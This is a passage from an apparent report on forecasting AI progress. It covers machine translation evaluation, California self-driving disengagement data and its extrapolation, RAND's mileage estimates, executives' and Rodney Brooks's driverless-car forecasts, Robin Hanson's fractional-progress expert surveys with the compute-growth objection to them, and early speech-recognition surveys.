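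For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate nearly every submitted system, without first eliminating the weaker ones by automatic score, and to compare translations directly. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) separated eight systems into seven groups in one sample where WMT's earlier ratings had put seven of the eight in the same group. It also found that machines now surpassed the human reference in accuracy, for which professional raters had preferred human translations in 2018.

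Individual ratings remain very noisy. Tencent had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English, and their scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of about 16 points. That is larger than any gap between people and machines in the 2025 table, so only averages over many passages can show whether people or machines score higher.

Machine translation is still weaker on specialised texts and less common languages. The organisers of WMT's 2026 terminology task described general systems as nearly human for widely used languages, but far from that level on scientific, technical and legal texts. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) presented a system for 1,600 languages, and people rated its translations in a sample of 57 language directions. They averaged 3.38 out of 5, where 4 meant "really good", compared with 2.67 for the strongest earlier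 systems. *Omnilingual MT* described this as a change from useless to useful for many of the directions.

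## Self-driving test records and the forecasts of driverless cars

Companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads chose their own streets, weather and drivers, so no two faced the same test, whereas speech and translation researchers can score two systems on the same recordings or texts. Forecasters still had an annual figure to use because California required every company to report its disengagements. Claims Journal (2020) described these reports as the only standardised measure of the technology, though the companies questioned their value.

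### What companies had to report

Any company with a California permit to test self-driving cars had to file reports listing the miles each car drove in automated mode every month. For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, the cause, and whether the car or a person had ended the automated driving. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the reports left out simulations, private roads, driving in other states, and commercial service under a "deployment permit". The department did not intend the reports to be used for comparing companies.

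The rule let companies judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. Waymo wrote in its *Disengagement Report* (2016) that its cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. When a test driver took over, engineers replayed the event in a simulator to predict what the car would have done. They also varied the speed and angle before deciding whether the event mattered for safety. Waymo reported 124 disengagements that year.

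Other companies counted disengagements differently. For 2016, Mercedes-Benz reported 336 in 673 miles and BMW reported one in 638 miles, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. Mercedes-Benz's rate was about 300 times BMW's, which is not a credible measure of the difference between their software. A year earlier, Bosch had described all its disengagements as planned tests, and Tesla had reported none (*Google self driving car accidents driver disengagements*, a copy of an article from The Verge). Tesla then reported 182 in 550 miles for 2016.

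Even the California DMV's descriptions of the rule conflict. When it adopted the definition, it wrote that companies should not have to report each routine disengagement, but in 2026, when it dropped the rule, it said the rule had covered "precautionary or routine interventions".

### Waymo's record

These are the miles per disengagement for Waymo and its closest rival in selected years. Each reporting year ended on November 30, and the first covered 14 months.

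| Reporting year | Waymo | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,244 | |
| 2016 | 5,128 | Cruise, 35 |
| 2017 | 5,595 | |
| 2018 | 11,017 | Cruise, 5,205 |
| 2019 | about 13,200 | Cruise, 12,221 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | Cruise, 28,520 |
| 2024 | about 10,000 | Zoox, about 28,000 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | Zoox, 60,682 |

Cruise belonged to General Motors (GM), and Zoox belongs to Amazon. Cruise's 2018 figure comes from *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), which used the state's data to estimate how many remote operators a fleet would need. Its 2019 figure comes from *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, another copied Verge article. Waymo's 2019 figure is converted from the rate of 76 disengagements per million miles in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reported both companies'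 2020 results. The 2024 figures are the least certain, because they come from a reader's comment in calvinfo's thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*. The 2025 figures come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*.

Up to 2020 this looked like a good series for a forecaster. Waymo's figure had risen every year, and 24-fold in total.

### Extending the line to the human crash rate

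*Safety Case Templates* gives a rate of 4.7 crashes per million miles for American drivers in 2018, or one every 213,000 miles. If Waymo's distance between disengagements keeps growing by a constant percentage, the time it needs to reach that figure is

Years = ln(213,000 / latest figure) / ln(yearly growth factor)

Between 2015 and 2020 the growth factor was 1.89. The 2020 figure had to grow another 7.1-fold, and ln 7.1 / ln 1.89 is about 3.1 years, so the line reaches the human crash rate at the end of 2023. Other pairs of years give other dates:

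| Waymo figures used | Growth a year | Reaches 213,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 and 2018 | 107% | end of 2022 |
| 2016 and 2018 | 47% | mid-2026 |
| 2015 and 2020 | 89% | end of 2023 |
| 2015 and 2025 | 31% | 2034 |

A straight line through the 2015 and 2020 figures takes until about 2052.

Waymo's actual figure for 2025 was less than a tenth of the target and a third below its 2020 figure. A forecaster who trusted the measure would have concluded that the technology had worsened. Over the same five years, Waymo expanded its driverless taxi service to five US cities.

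Cruise had the steepest trend. Its distance between disengagements grew about 800-fold from 2016 to 2020, and would have reached 213,000 miles in early 2022 if the trend had continued. GM suspended Cruise's service in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and closed it in December 2024. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts this in his yearly review of his own forecasts (Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*), and adds that Cruise had not been entirely open about its safety problems.

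### Why the projected dates mean little

The calculation treats every disengagement as a crash, but very few involve one. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an analysis of the early reports that found one accident for every 178 disengagements. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* counted 2,578 disengagements in the 2016 reports, none of which led to an accident. At one crash per 178 disengagements, Waymo's 1,244 miles per disengagement would become about 221,000 miles per crash, and Waymo would already have matched human drivers in 2015. That date is no more believable than 2034, because the ratio pools all the companies and the test drivers were there to prevent crashes.

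Waymo's total also combined two largely unrelated trends. From 2015 to 2016, cases in which the car detected a fault in itself fell from 0.64 to 0.07 per 1,000 miles. Cases in which the driver took over for safety, which are closer to what a passenger would care about, fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. If the two trends are extrapolated separately, the first reaches one case per 213,000 miles in early 2018 and the second in about 2032. *Areas of Improvement* cites later research that similarly found that automatic disengagements declined with experience while the rate of manual ones stayed high.

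How often a driver takes over depends on the driver as well as the car. Waymo told its test drivers to take control if they had any doubt. A company with less cautious drivers would report fewer takeovers for the same software.

The distance between disengagements also depends on where the cars drive. Waymo's 2016 miles were mostly on suburban streets around Mountain View, and a company that moves to a harder city can see its figure fall even as its software improves. California's rules may have strengthened this effect. Once a company had a deployment permit, its reports no longer included commercial driving, only test miles, which probably included new vehicles and unfamiliar places. That could explain why Waymo's figure was lower in 2025 than in 2020, although the totals alone can't confirm it. The cause is also uncertain for Nuro, a smaller company whose figure fell from 2,044 miles in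 2024 to 646 in 2025.

Zoox had only 20 disengagements in 2025, so chance alone gives its miles per disengagement a 95% range of roughly 39,000 to 99,000. Its lead over Waymo on this measure is too large to be due to chance, but Brooks still considers Zoox a very distant second as a working service.

An average per mile is also a poor guide to events that affect many cars at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service. Years of ordinary driving would not have revealed this problem, because a request from a single car causes no trouble.

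### How many miles it takes to measure the risk of death

A forecaster could avoid disengagements altogether and wait for enough miles to compare deaths. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how long that would take. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If self-driving cars carried exactly the same risk, r per mile, the chance that they would cover n miles without a death would be about

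e^(−r × n)

If r is the human death rate per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death at that rate falls to 5% when n = ln 20 / r, or 3.0 / 0.0000000109, which is about 275 million miles. If driverless cars drove that far without a death, we could conclude with 95% confidence that they were no more deadly than human drivers.

Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quoted RAND's estimate that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. When RAND's report came out, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to Paddock, quoted in Fortune (2016).

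The figure of 275 million miles assumes the best case, in which there are no deaths. By the same method, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's estimate that showing the cars are 20% safer than people takes about 5 billion miles, but criticises the statistical method behind that figure as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes.

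Driverless Future objected that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes changes the required distance only to 291 million miles, or to 67 million if 50% confidence is enough.

A more serious objection is that developers already have some confidence in a car's safety before test driving starts. In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher pointed out that nobody would build a self-driving car without taking abundant precautions. He and his colleagues therefore calculated how much test miles add to the developer's existing confidence. Counting that confidence can reduce the mileage needed, but only if the evidence behind it is good, and outsiders rarely see that evidence. Kalra and Paddock themselves concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety and that the industry needed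 other methods.

An absence of deaths in early self-driving tests is weak evidence of safety, because the cars drove too few miles. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covered 6.1 million miles, more than 500 years of driving for an average American. Human drivers would cause about 0.07 deaths on average over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 94% chance of causing none. Crashes of all kinds are far more common than deaths, so comparing crash rates requires far fewer miles.

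### What companies and executives predicted

None of this stopped companies from announcing dates. These are some of the best-known forecasts:

| Forecast | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Sergey Brin, 2012: ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars | within five years | Waymo carried members of the public in Phoenix in 2017, with safety drivers |
| Nissan, 2013: several affordable self-driving models | 2020 | it sold none |
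| Ford, 2016: a large fleet of fully self-driving taxis | 2021 | no service; Ford gave up on its partner Argo AI in 2022 |
| GM, 2017: large-scale driverless taxi service in dense cities | 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 and closed in 2024 |
| Tesla's Elon Musk, 2019: more than a million robotaxis | 2020 | about 30 cars in Austin in 2025, each with a safety monitor |

Brin's forecast was the most accurate because it was the least ambitious. By 2017, people who lived in certain suburbs could ride in a self-driving car with an employee at the wheel. The other forecasts were about large-scale products or services, none of which arrived on time.

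Brooks's larger collection has 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some as early as 2018. By his count, none had come true by January 2026.

That count depends partly on how Brooks defines self-driving. He doesn't accept Waymo's service as driverless, because remote workers can tell a stuck car what to do. A reader in calvinfo's thread called this "heavy handed rules lawyering" and argued that a car that goes 10,000 miles between disengagements should count as self-driving. Passengers do ride with nobody at the wheel, which supports the reader's view, but disengagement reports don't count requests for remote advice, which Brooks says people believe occur every few miles. Even under a looser definition, the forecasts of driverless cars that people could buy would still be wrong.

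### Brooks's own predictions

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions of his own and promised to review them every year until 2050. He had worked in AI and robotics for four decades and based them on how fast technologies usually spread, without fitting a curve to test results. Most took the form "no earlier than" a given year:

| Prediction for the US | Date | Position by mid-2026 |
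|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops | no earlier than 2021 | Cruise and Waymo have offered driverless rides, with remote help |
| Such taxis in 10 major cities | no earlier than 2025 | Waymo served five in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| A city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | no earlier than 2027, by 2031 | no sign of one |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | no earlier than 2028 | Brooks has already marked it correct |
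| Taxis that stop anywhere within an area | no earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by 2024 |

In his latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks marked his 50-city prediction correct 18 months early. Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to fifty during 2027 to prove him wrong. For this prediction, he relaxed his definition to count services with remote help.

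Brooks's record is much better than the executives', but the form of his predictions helped. A "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the technology arrives before the stated date, so a forecaster can reduce the risk of error by choosing a late date. Brooks's forecast for taxis that stop anywhere did face an early arrival. He conceded that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" eight years before his date, but he declined to count the forecast as a miss because Waymo uses remote workers and is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops. By the ordinary meaning of the words, he was too pessimistic. His only driving prediction with a latest date, the ban on human drivers by 2031, looks too optimistic, as he acknowledges.

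### Why the forecasts were too early

Engineers often blame the "long tail", the many situations that are each rare but together common. Waymo's list of causes for its 124 disengagements in 2016 shows why forecasters could see little of the long tail in the early data. Software discrepancies caused 51, unwanted manoeuvres 30 and perception errors 20, while weather, roadworks, emergency vehicles and debris together accounted for seven. Developers could fix many of the common faults quickly, which made the curve rise steeply, but forecasters couldn't tell from that rise how many unusual situations remained.

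Brooks encountered one of these situations outside his house in San Francisco in November 2025. A delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet on a steep, narrow street, and an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past the overhanging load. He stood in its way each time. He thought any human driver would have understood the scene and turned around, and he inferred that a remote worker eventually told the car to do so.

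Regulation explains less of the delay, because companies could launch in states with looser rules. Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers* reported that California proposed in December 2015 to require a licensed driver behind the wheel at all times, which would have ruled out the cars without steering wheels that Google was planning. But Waymo opened its first service in Arizona, and if the technology had been ready in 2020, Ford and Nissan could also have sold it outside California.

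Cost is a better explanation for the slow spread. Waymo had raised $5.6 billion to expand, and one estimate that Brooks cites put its fleet at about 1,800 cars in August 2025. Without drivers, Waymo also needs remote advisers, people to clean and charge the cars, and gig workers who earn around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether the business is profitable.

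Companies also had reasons to be optimistic in public. They needed investors, and Tesla sold its customers software on the understanding that their cars would soon be able to work as taxis. These incentives help explain why the errors were all too optimistic, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Brooks had no self-driving car to sell and was still too hopeful about cities clearing their streets for driverless cars.

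Much of the remaining error came from assuming that wide availability would immediately follow a first service. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, not far from many of the promised dates, but five years later it operated in only five cities. Insurance Journal (2018) distinguished the two, writing that the introduction of self-driving cars in large numbers could be "a decade or more away", which has held up better than any forecast in the table of company promises.

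Sceptics could also be hasty. In January 2024, after authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets of San Francisco, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that events had proved the doubters right, but Waymo's largest expansion came later.

### Services and records in 2026

At the start of 2026, Waymo served San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, and it planned to add Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando during the year. In May it withdrew its cars from freeways after several safety incidents, and on July 4 its cars contributed to hours of traffic jams in San Francisco. Zoox served small areas of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla's taxis still had a person in a front seat or in a car following behind, according to Brooks's latest review. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) oversees robotaxi services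 in the state, and its *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* shows that Waymo was the only company that filed reports in the programme for commercial passenger service for the first half of 2026.

Crash records now allow a more direct comparison with human drivers, at least for Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, reached the conclusion in the title of *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* after adjusting for the fact that companies must report crashes that human drivers often don't. It could not make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Tesla, for example, had reported at least seven accidents in Austin by October 2025, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing the distance driven.

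California's new rules fill part of this gap. Companies must report their mileage in commercial service as well as in testing, along with system failures, hard braking, and cases in which a driverless car gets stuck, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). These measures better reflect what passengers and other road users experience, but the new data can't be joined to the old data in one continuous series.

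In California, a company can apply to run ordinary driverless cars commercially after 100,000 miles of testing, half of them without a driver. That is still only about 1/2,750 of the distance RAND calculated, so approval rests mainly on a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules forbid "unreasonable risk" without defining it.

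Forecasters still use disengagements. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, compared driving with programming and mathematics by converting the distance Tesla's cars cover between disengagements into hours of human driving. It found that this time doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for software and reasoning tasks. Waymo's distance between disengagements in California doubled about every 13 months from 2015 to 2020, but about every 30 months from 2015 to 2025, so Tesla's rate could change as much when more years are included.

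The Tesla data came from surveys and from apps that owners chose to install, and METR warned that people may switch the system on only where they expect it to work. METR considered it a bigger problem that the trend line for self-driving cars left out Waymo, which didn't publish the figures METR needed. Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla and was running most of the driverless taxis.

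## Expert estimates of the fraction of the way to human level

Many parts of AI, such as drawing analogies and representing knowledge, have no yearly performance measure comparable to an Elo rating or a word error rate, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, proposed asking experienced researchers to estimate fractional progress, meaning the share of the distance to human level that their subfield had covered in a given period.

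### Hanson's method and his respondents

In 2012, after a conference on probability in AI, Hanson guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that this area had come 5 to 10% of the way to human ability in 20 years, without noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference with 20 years' experience roughly agreed. Until 2017, Hanson kept asking researchers he met at talks, workshops and private events for such estimates, and often asked whether progress was speeding up.

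If a subfield covers a share f of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same pace, then

Years remaining = 20 / f − 20

An answer of 5% implies 380 more years to human level, 10% implies 180, and 20% implies 80. When the percentages are small, a difference of 5 or 10 points changes the forecast date by a century or more.

Hanson first concluded only that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps a great many centuries. He later wrote in *The Age of Em* that half of the subfields would take about two to four centuries to reach human level. He expected a broadly capable AI to take longer, because it would probably need human-level ability in most subfields.

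He asked people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it 20 years earlier, so that they couldn't pick out, in hindsight, the areas where progress had been greatest. Someone who answered for "deep learning" in 2015, for example, would be describing an area that had become prominent because it worked.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers. The last column below applies the formula to each of them:

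| Respondent and year | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Pace | Human level on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | analogical reasoning | 5% | steady | 2392 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | knowledge representation | 10% | steady | 2192 |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | computer-assisted training | under 1% | | after 3993 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | natural language processing | 20% | | 2093 |
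| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | robotic grasping | under 1% | faster | after 3994 |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | early human vision | 5% | slower | 2394 |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | constraint reasoning | 10% | slower | 2195 |
| Margaret Boden, 2015 | none in particular | 5% | | 2395 |
| David Kelley, 2015 | big data analysis | 5% | faster | 2395 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | language | 10% | faster | 2196 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | robotics | 5% | faster | 2396 |
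| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | | after 5997 |

Boi Faltings and Kautz also assessed constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding values that meet a set of conditions. Faltings said programs had already passed human level 20 years earlier, while Kautz said they had been at human level then and had since gone beyond it. Peter Norvig gave no percentage, but said that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable and that deeper question answering still had far to go.

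Cardie and Kautz, answering three years apart, both estimated how far the field had come toward human level in language. Their estimates differ by a factor of two, which is a small disagreement about a quantity that nobody has measured, but they imply dates for reaching human level that are about a century apart. Neither date is absurd given their answers.

The sample was also haphazard. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cited "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of survey participants chosen without objective criteria. Some answers weren't independent either. Norvig gave his after hearing Hanson speak, and said he agreed with Cardie and Faltings.

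Reports of acceleration became more common over the five years. Up to the end of 2014, only one of five answers, Dollar's, reported it (counting the conference group as one answer). From 2015 onwards, three of four respondents did. Kelley dated the change to the previous two or three years, and Kautz and Legault to the previous five. During this period, neural networks overtook older methods in image and speech recognition. A forecaster who used only the percentages would have ignored this information.

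### The 2016 survey

In 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators put a similar question to a larger group of researchers who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and how long they had worked in it. They then estimated how far the area had come since they started, as a fraction of the distance from that starting point to software with roughly human-level abilities at the area's tasks.

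AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) converted 107 of the 111 answers into dates, excluding those from people who said their area had already reached human level. It used Hanson's calculation but replaced his 20 years with each person's own time in the field. For example, if someone had seen 20% of the progress needed in six years, all of it would take 30 years at that rate, leaving 24 years from 2016 or 20 from 2020.

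| Respondents | Answers | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| All | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| Hanson's sample | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |

A single answer of 5% in 2012 implies a total of 400 years. Subtracting the 20 years already past and the eight from 2012 to 2020 gives the 372 years in the last row. The median falls there because five people in Hanson's list said 5%.

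Hanson had surveyed only people with long experience, so he suggested separating out that group in the 2016 survey. This closes much of the gap between the two surveys, but 142 years is still well under half of 372, and it is based on eight people. The surveys also covered different fields. Everyone in the 2016 sample worked on machine learning, so it included nobody from analogical reasoning or knowledge representation. AI Impacts noted that the missing fields might matter for human-level AI, and that some of the necessary fields might not exist yet. In either case, the shorter estimates would be too short. But a few subfields might be enough, and then the date for the median subfield would be too late.

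People who named a broad area, such as machine learning as a whole, gave answers that implied a median of 32 years to human level, while those who named a narrower one, such as robotics, implied 44. This is odd, because machine learning as a whole can hardly reach human level before its parts do. The overall median does agree with the same survey's direct estimate of an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2056, though this could be a coincidence.

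### Why veterans gave later dates

Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress in their area was accelerating, and acceleration alone can make veterans and newcomers disagree about how much time remains, even if both describe the past accurately. Suppose a field covers 1% of the distance to human level a year for 15 years and then 3% a year for five. A veteran of all 20 years has seen the field cover 30% of the distance and calculates that the rest will take 47 years. A newcomer who has seen only the last five years calculates 23.

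The newcomer makes the better forecast if the recent pace lasts, because the veteran's average includes 15 years that no longer matter, but the longer average is safer if the recent pace was a temporary burst. AI Impacts also suggested that people new to a field may overrate what they have just seen. The survey can't separate these explanations, because it didn't follow the same people over time.

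### The objection from exponential growth

A more basic problem is that nobody told the respondents what a percentage of the distance meant. Mark Xu, in an argument based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, illustrated this problem with savings that grow by 10% a year. A saver who starts with $1 and wants $10 billion has a tenth of the target after about 217 years. Linear extrapolation from the amount saved would put the target almost 2,000 years away, but the saver reaches it about 24 years later, around year 241.

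The same arithmetic applies to Hanson's typical answer. If a subfield has covered 5% of the distance in 20 years, covering the rest at the same rate would take another 380 years. But if the quantity behind that 5% doubles every two years, the remaining 20-fold growth takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3, doublings, which is under nine years.

The respondents may already have been thinking in doublings, so that 5% meant a twentieth of the doublings required. Linear extrapolation would then be the right method, provided the doublings continued. Xu and Shulman's main argument, which addresses this case, is that researchers made their 5% of progress while the computation available to them grew about 1,000-fold, so projecting the same rate of progress for 372 years assumes that computation will keep growing at that pace.

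They estimated it in two steps:

- If the world economy grows by 3.5% a year, the money available for the largest training run grows about 10⁵-fold in 372 years.
- If the price of computation falls tenfold every 7.7 years, as it had in the past, each dollar buys about 10⁴⁸ times as much.

Together these give about 10⁵³ times more computation. GPT-3, the leading language model when they wrote, took about 10²³ operations to train, so the projected run would use 10⁷⁶. Xu and Shulman acknowledged that this exceeds physical limits. It is also vastly more than their estimate for all of evolution, which produced human intelligence without anyone designing it. They concluded that human-level AI can't need nearly that much, and that the straight line must be wrong. The 142-year estimate leads to about 10⁴³ operations, which they found more arguable but still extremely high.

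In their view, people perceive most progress as coming near the end, so the last few tenfold increases in computation count for much more than the first few. They pointed out that chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce humans, yet few people would rate a machine with a chimpanzee's abilities as 90% of the way to human level.

The argument has a gap, since computation may not be the only obstacle. If researchers lack the right ideas, they could be stuck however large their computers are, and the time to human level would depend on how fast the ideas came. The argument also doesn't give a date. It shows that 372 more years of growth like that of 1992 to 2012 would provide far more computation than needed, but it doesn't show how much less would be enough.

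AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) offers some evidence on how researchers weigh these inputs. One question asked how much less AI would have progressed over a recent period if computing had become only five times cheaper, instead of 20 times. The median answer was 60% less. Respondents should have answered 46% if they thought each doubling added the same amount of progress, or 79% if they thought progress rose in proportion to the computation a dollar buys. The median falls between these figures, which fits the idea that later doublings add more than earlier ones. But these were quick guesses, and the median loss was also 50% for halving progress in algorithms and 50% for halving the work on training data. The three losses add up to more than 100%, so respondents can't have been thinking of the inputs as separate contributions.

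### Hanson's case for the long estimate

Hanson did not reply to the draft Xu and Shulman sent him, so this account of his side relies on what he said elsewhere. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he argued that veterans are the best judges of how much remains to be done because they have met so many kinds of problem. He said they can look at AlphaGo and list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than other tasks, while newcomers are more likely to think that a machine that can play Go will soon do everything, as people thought about chess in the 1960s.

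Hanson had been that newcomer himself. He said in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that he moved to Silicon Valley in 1984 because he believed excited press reports about AI. He counted bursts of such excitement roughly every 30 years since the 1910s, each set off by impressive demonstrations. In *This AI boom will also bust*, Hanson wrote that an innovation that improves all pipes could be worth a great deal, but one that improves only the very largest would miss most of the value if that value lay in many small uses.

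Hanson also distrusted the dates that researchers gave when asked for them directly. People gave much later dates for when most workers would lose their jobs than for when computers could do nearly everything, although he thought the first should closely follow the second. His explanation was that people answer a question about AI in general with a simple theory, whereas a question about their own subfield reminds them of the problems they have failed to solve for 20 years. This is a good reason to prefer his question, but it doesn't answer Xu and Shulman's objection, which applies to the division that follows.

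Hanson told AI Impacts that computers had long ago passed the estimated processing power of a cockroach, but that no machine could yet do everything a cockroach does. More hardware was therefore not enough. He saw intelligence as many specialised tools, most of which researchers would have to build one at a time.

His other answer was that exponential growth in computing can produce steady progress. In his blog post *Lognormal Jobs*, he imagined that each job needs a certain amount of computing power before a machine can take it over, and that these amounts span many orders of magnitude. Each doubling of computing power would then automate a similar number of further jobs, at least across the broad middle of the range. He found no increase in the rate of automation in data on some 900 kinds of US job from 1999 to 2019, which seemed to support this view.

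If progress follows inputs in this way, however, the forecast should be based on doublings of inputs instead of years, and those doublings sped up just as Hanson began his survey. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, according to an estimate by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that Hernandez and Brown later used. At Hanson's typical rate of 5% of the distance to human level for every 1,000-fold increase, that growth would bring about 9% more in six years, compared with 1.5% in a forecast based on years. The comparison is rough because the largest runs grew at a different rate from the computing available to every researcher. But even the higher forecast leaves most fields with more than 80% of the distance to cover in 2018.

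### The respondents' fields in 2025 and 2026

Extending the survey answers in a straight line also implies how far each field should have come by now, which can be checked without waiting until 2392. Cardie's answer implies that language processing should be a third of the way to human level by 2026, and Kautz's implies 15%. Both figures are far too low. In WMT's 2025 test, professional raters scored the best machine above the human translator for most language pairs. Language models also write, summarise and answer detailed questions well enough that few people would place them only a third of the way to human level. Deeper question answering, which Norvig had singled out as unfinished, is now one of their main uses.

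Mitchell's answer implies that analogical reasoning should be 8.5% of the way to human level. Her early work used puzzles about strings of letters, in which a program sees one string change and has to change another in the same way. In the early 2020s a critic of Hanson's method tried ten such puzzles on an OpenAI language model, and it solved nine. It failed the one that asked how "z" should change if "a" becomes "ab". The model answered "zb", but the expected answer was "zy", which goes backwards because no letter follows "z". Ten puzzles is a very small sample, the model may have seen similar ones in its training text, and letter strings are a deliberately simplified form of analogy. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a field that had covered less than a tenth of the distance, and models have improved a great deal since.

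In his 2012 post, Hanson also described the demonstration that impressed him most at that year's conference, a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Judges found 26.7% of its sentences true and 7.9% relevant to the main event. He called this "actually pretty impressive", and for 2012 it was. A developer today would treat scores that low as a fault, since current models describe ordinary scenes in fluent paragraphs.

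Several other answers are difficult to check. Knowledge representation and computer-assisted training have no agreed human score. Meese studied vision in people, so his 5% estimate may have referred to scientific understanding of the eye and brain, which isn't something a machine can match. Constraint satisfaction had already reached human level before the survey began, so it can't be used to test the forecast.

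Robotics is the best remaining case for slow progress. The critic who tried the letter puzzles thought that most of the survey's estimates had proved wrong, but suggested that grasping had roughly reached human level only in simulation. Dollar's answer implies that grasping is still less than 2% of the way to human level. That is probably too low as well, though there is much less evidence for grasping than for language.

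Hanson also told Future of Life Institute that the most direct sign of a big change would be customers paying for systems such as GPT-3. He had bet his colleague Alex Tabarrok that such products would bring in less than $1 billion over about ten years, and a forecasting site put the odds at roughly even. OpenAI alone had reached $10 billion in revenue by June 2025, according to Paoli (2025), in *Mark Cuban says OpenAI ‘earned every penny’*. If ChatGPT counts as such a product, Hanson was wrong by at least a factor of ten, with years of the bet remaining.

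The argument about booms continued after the bet ended. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) quoted a description of programming as a profession being "dramatically refactored" by AI, but still asked whether the year was another cycle of hype. An investment boom can end even after the technology has passed human level at some tasks. Hanson's broader milestone, when computers and software earn as much as human workers, has not yet been reached. Its date depends on how quickly businesses adopt the systems as well as on what the systems can do, so researchers' estimates for their own subfields were unlikely to establish when it would come.

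## Expert surveys that put dates on specific milestones

Hanson asked researchers how far their field had come and calculated a date from their answers. In other surveys, such as the 1989 poll at the computer chess championship, respondents estimate when a specific event will happen. Anyone can check these estimates once the date has passed, and repeating the question every few years shows whether the predicted date changes.

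### Five surveys of speech researchers

In 1997 Roger Moore gave a sheet of twelve statements to people at a workshop on automatic speech recognition in Santa Barbara, California. One read "TV closed captioning is automatic and pervasive". Respondents wrote the year in which each statement would become true, or an X for "never". He repeated the survey at the same workshop every six years and added statements until 2015. Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, give the results for the original twelve:

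| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |
| Median year | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Years ahead | 13 | 17 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| Answers of "never" | 17% | 22% | 28% | 17% | 2% |

Attendees at the 1997 workshop found the results so negative that they agreed not to publish them, in case the findings discouraged funding agencies. Moore published the figures eight years later in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (2005).

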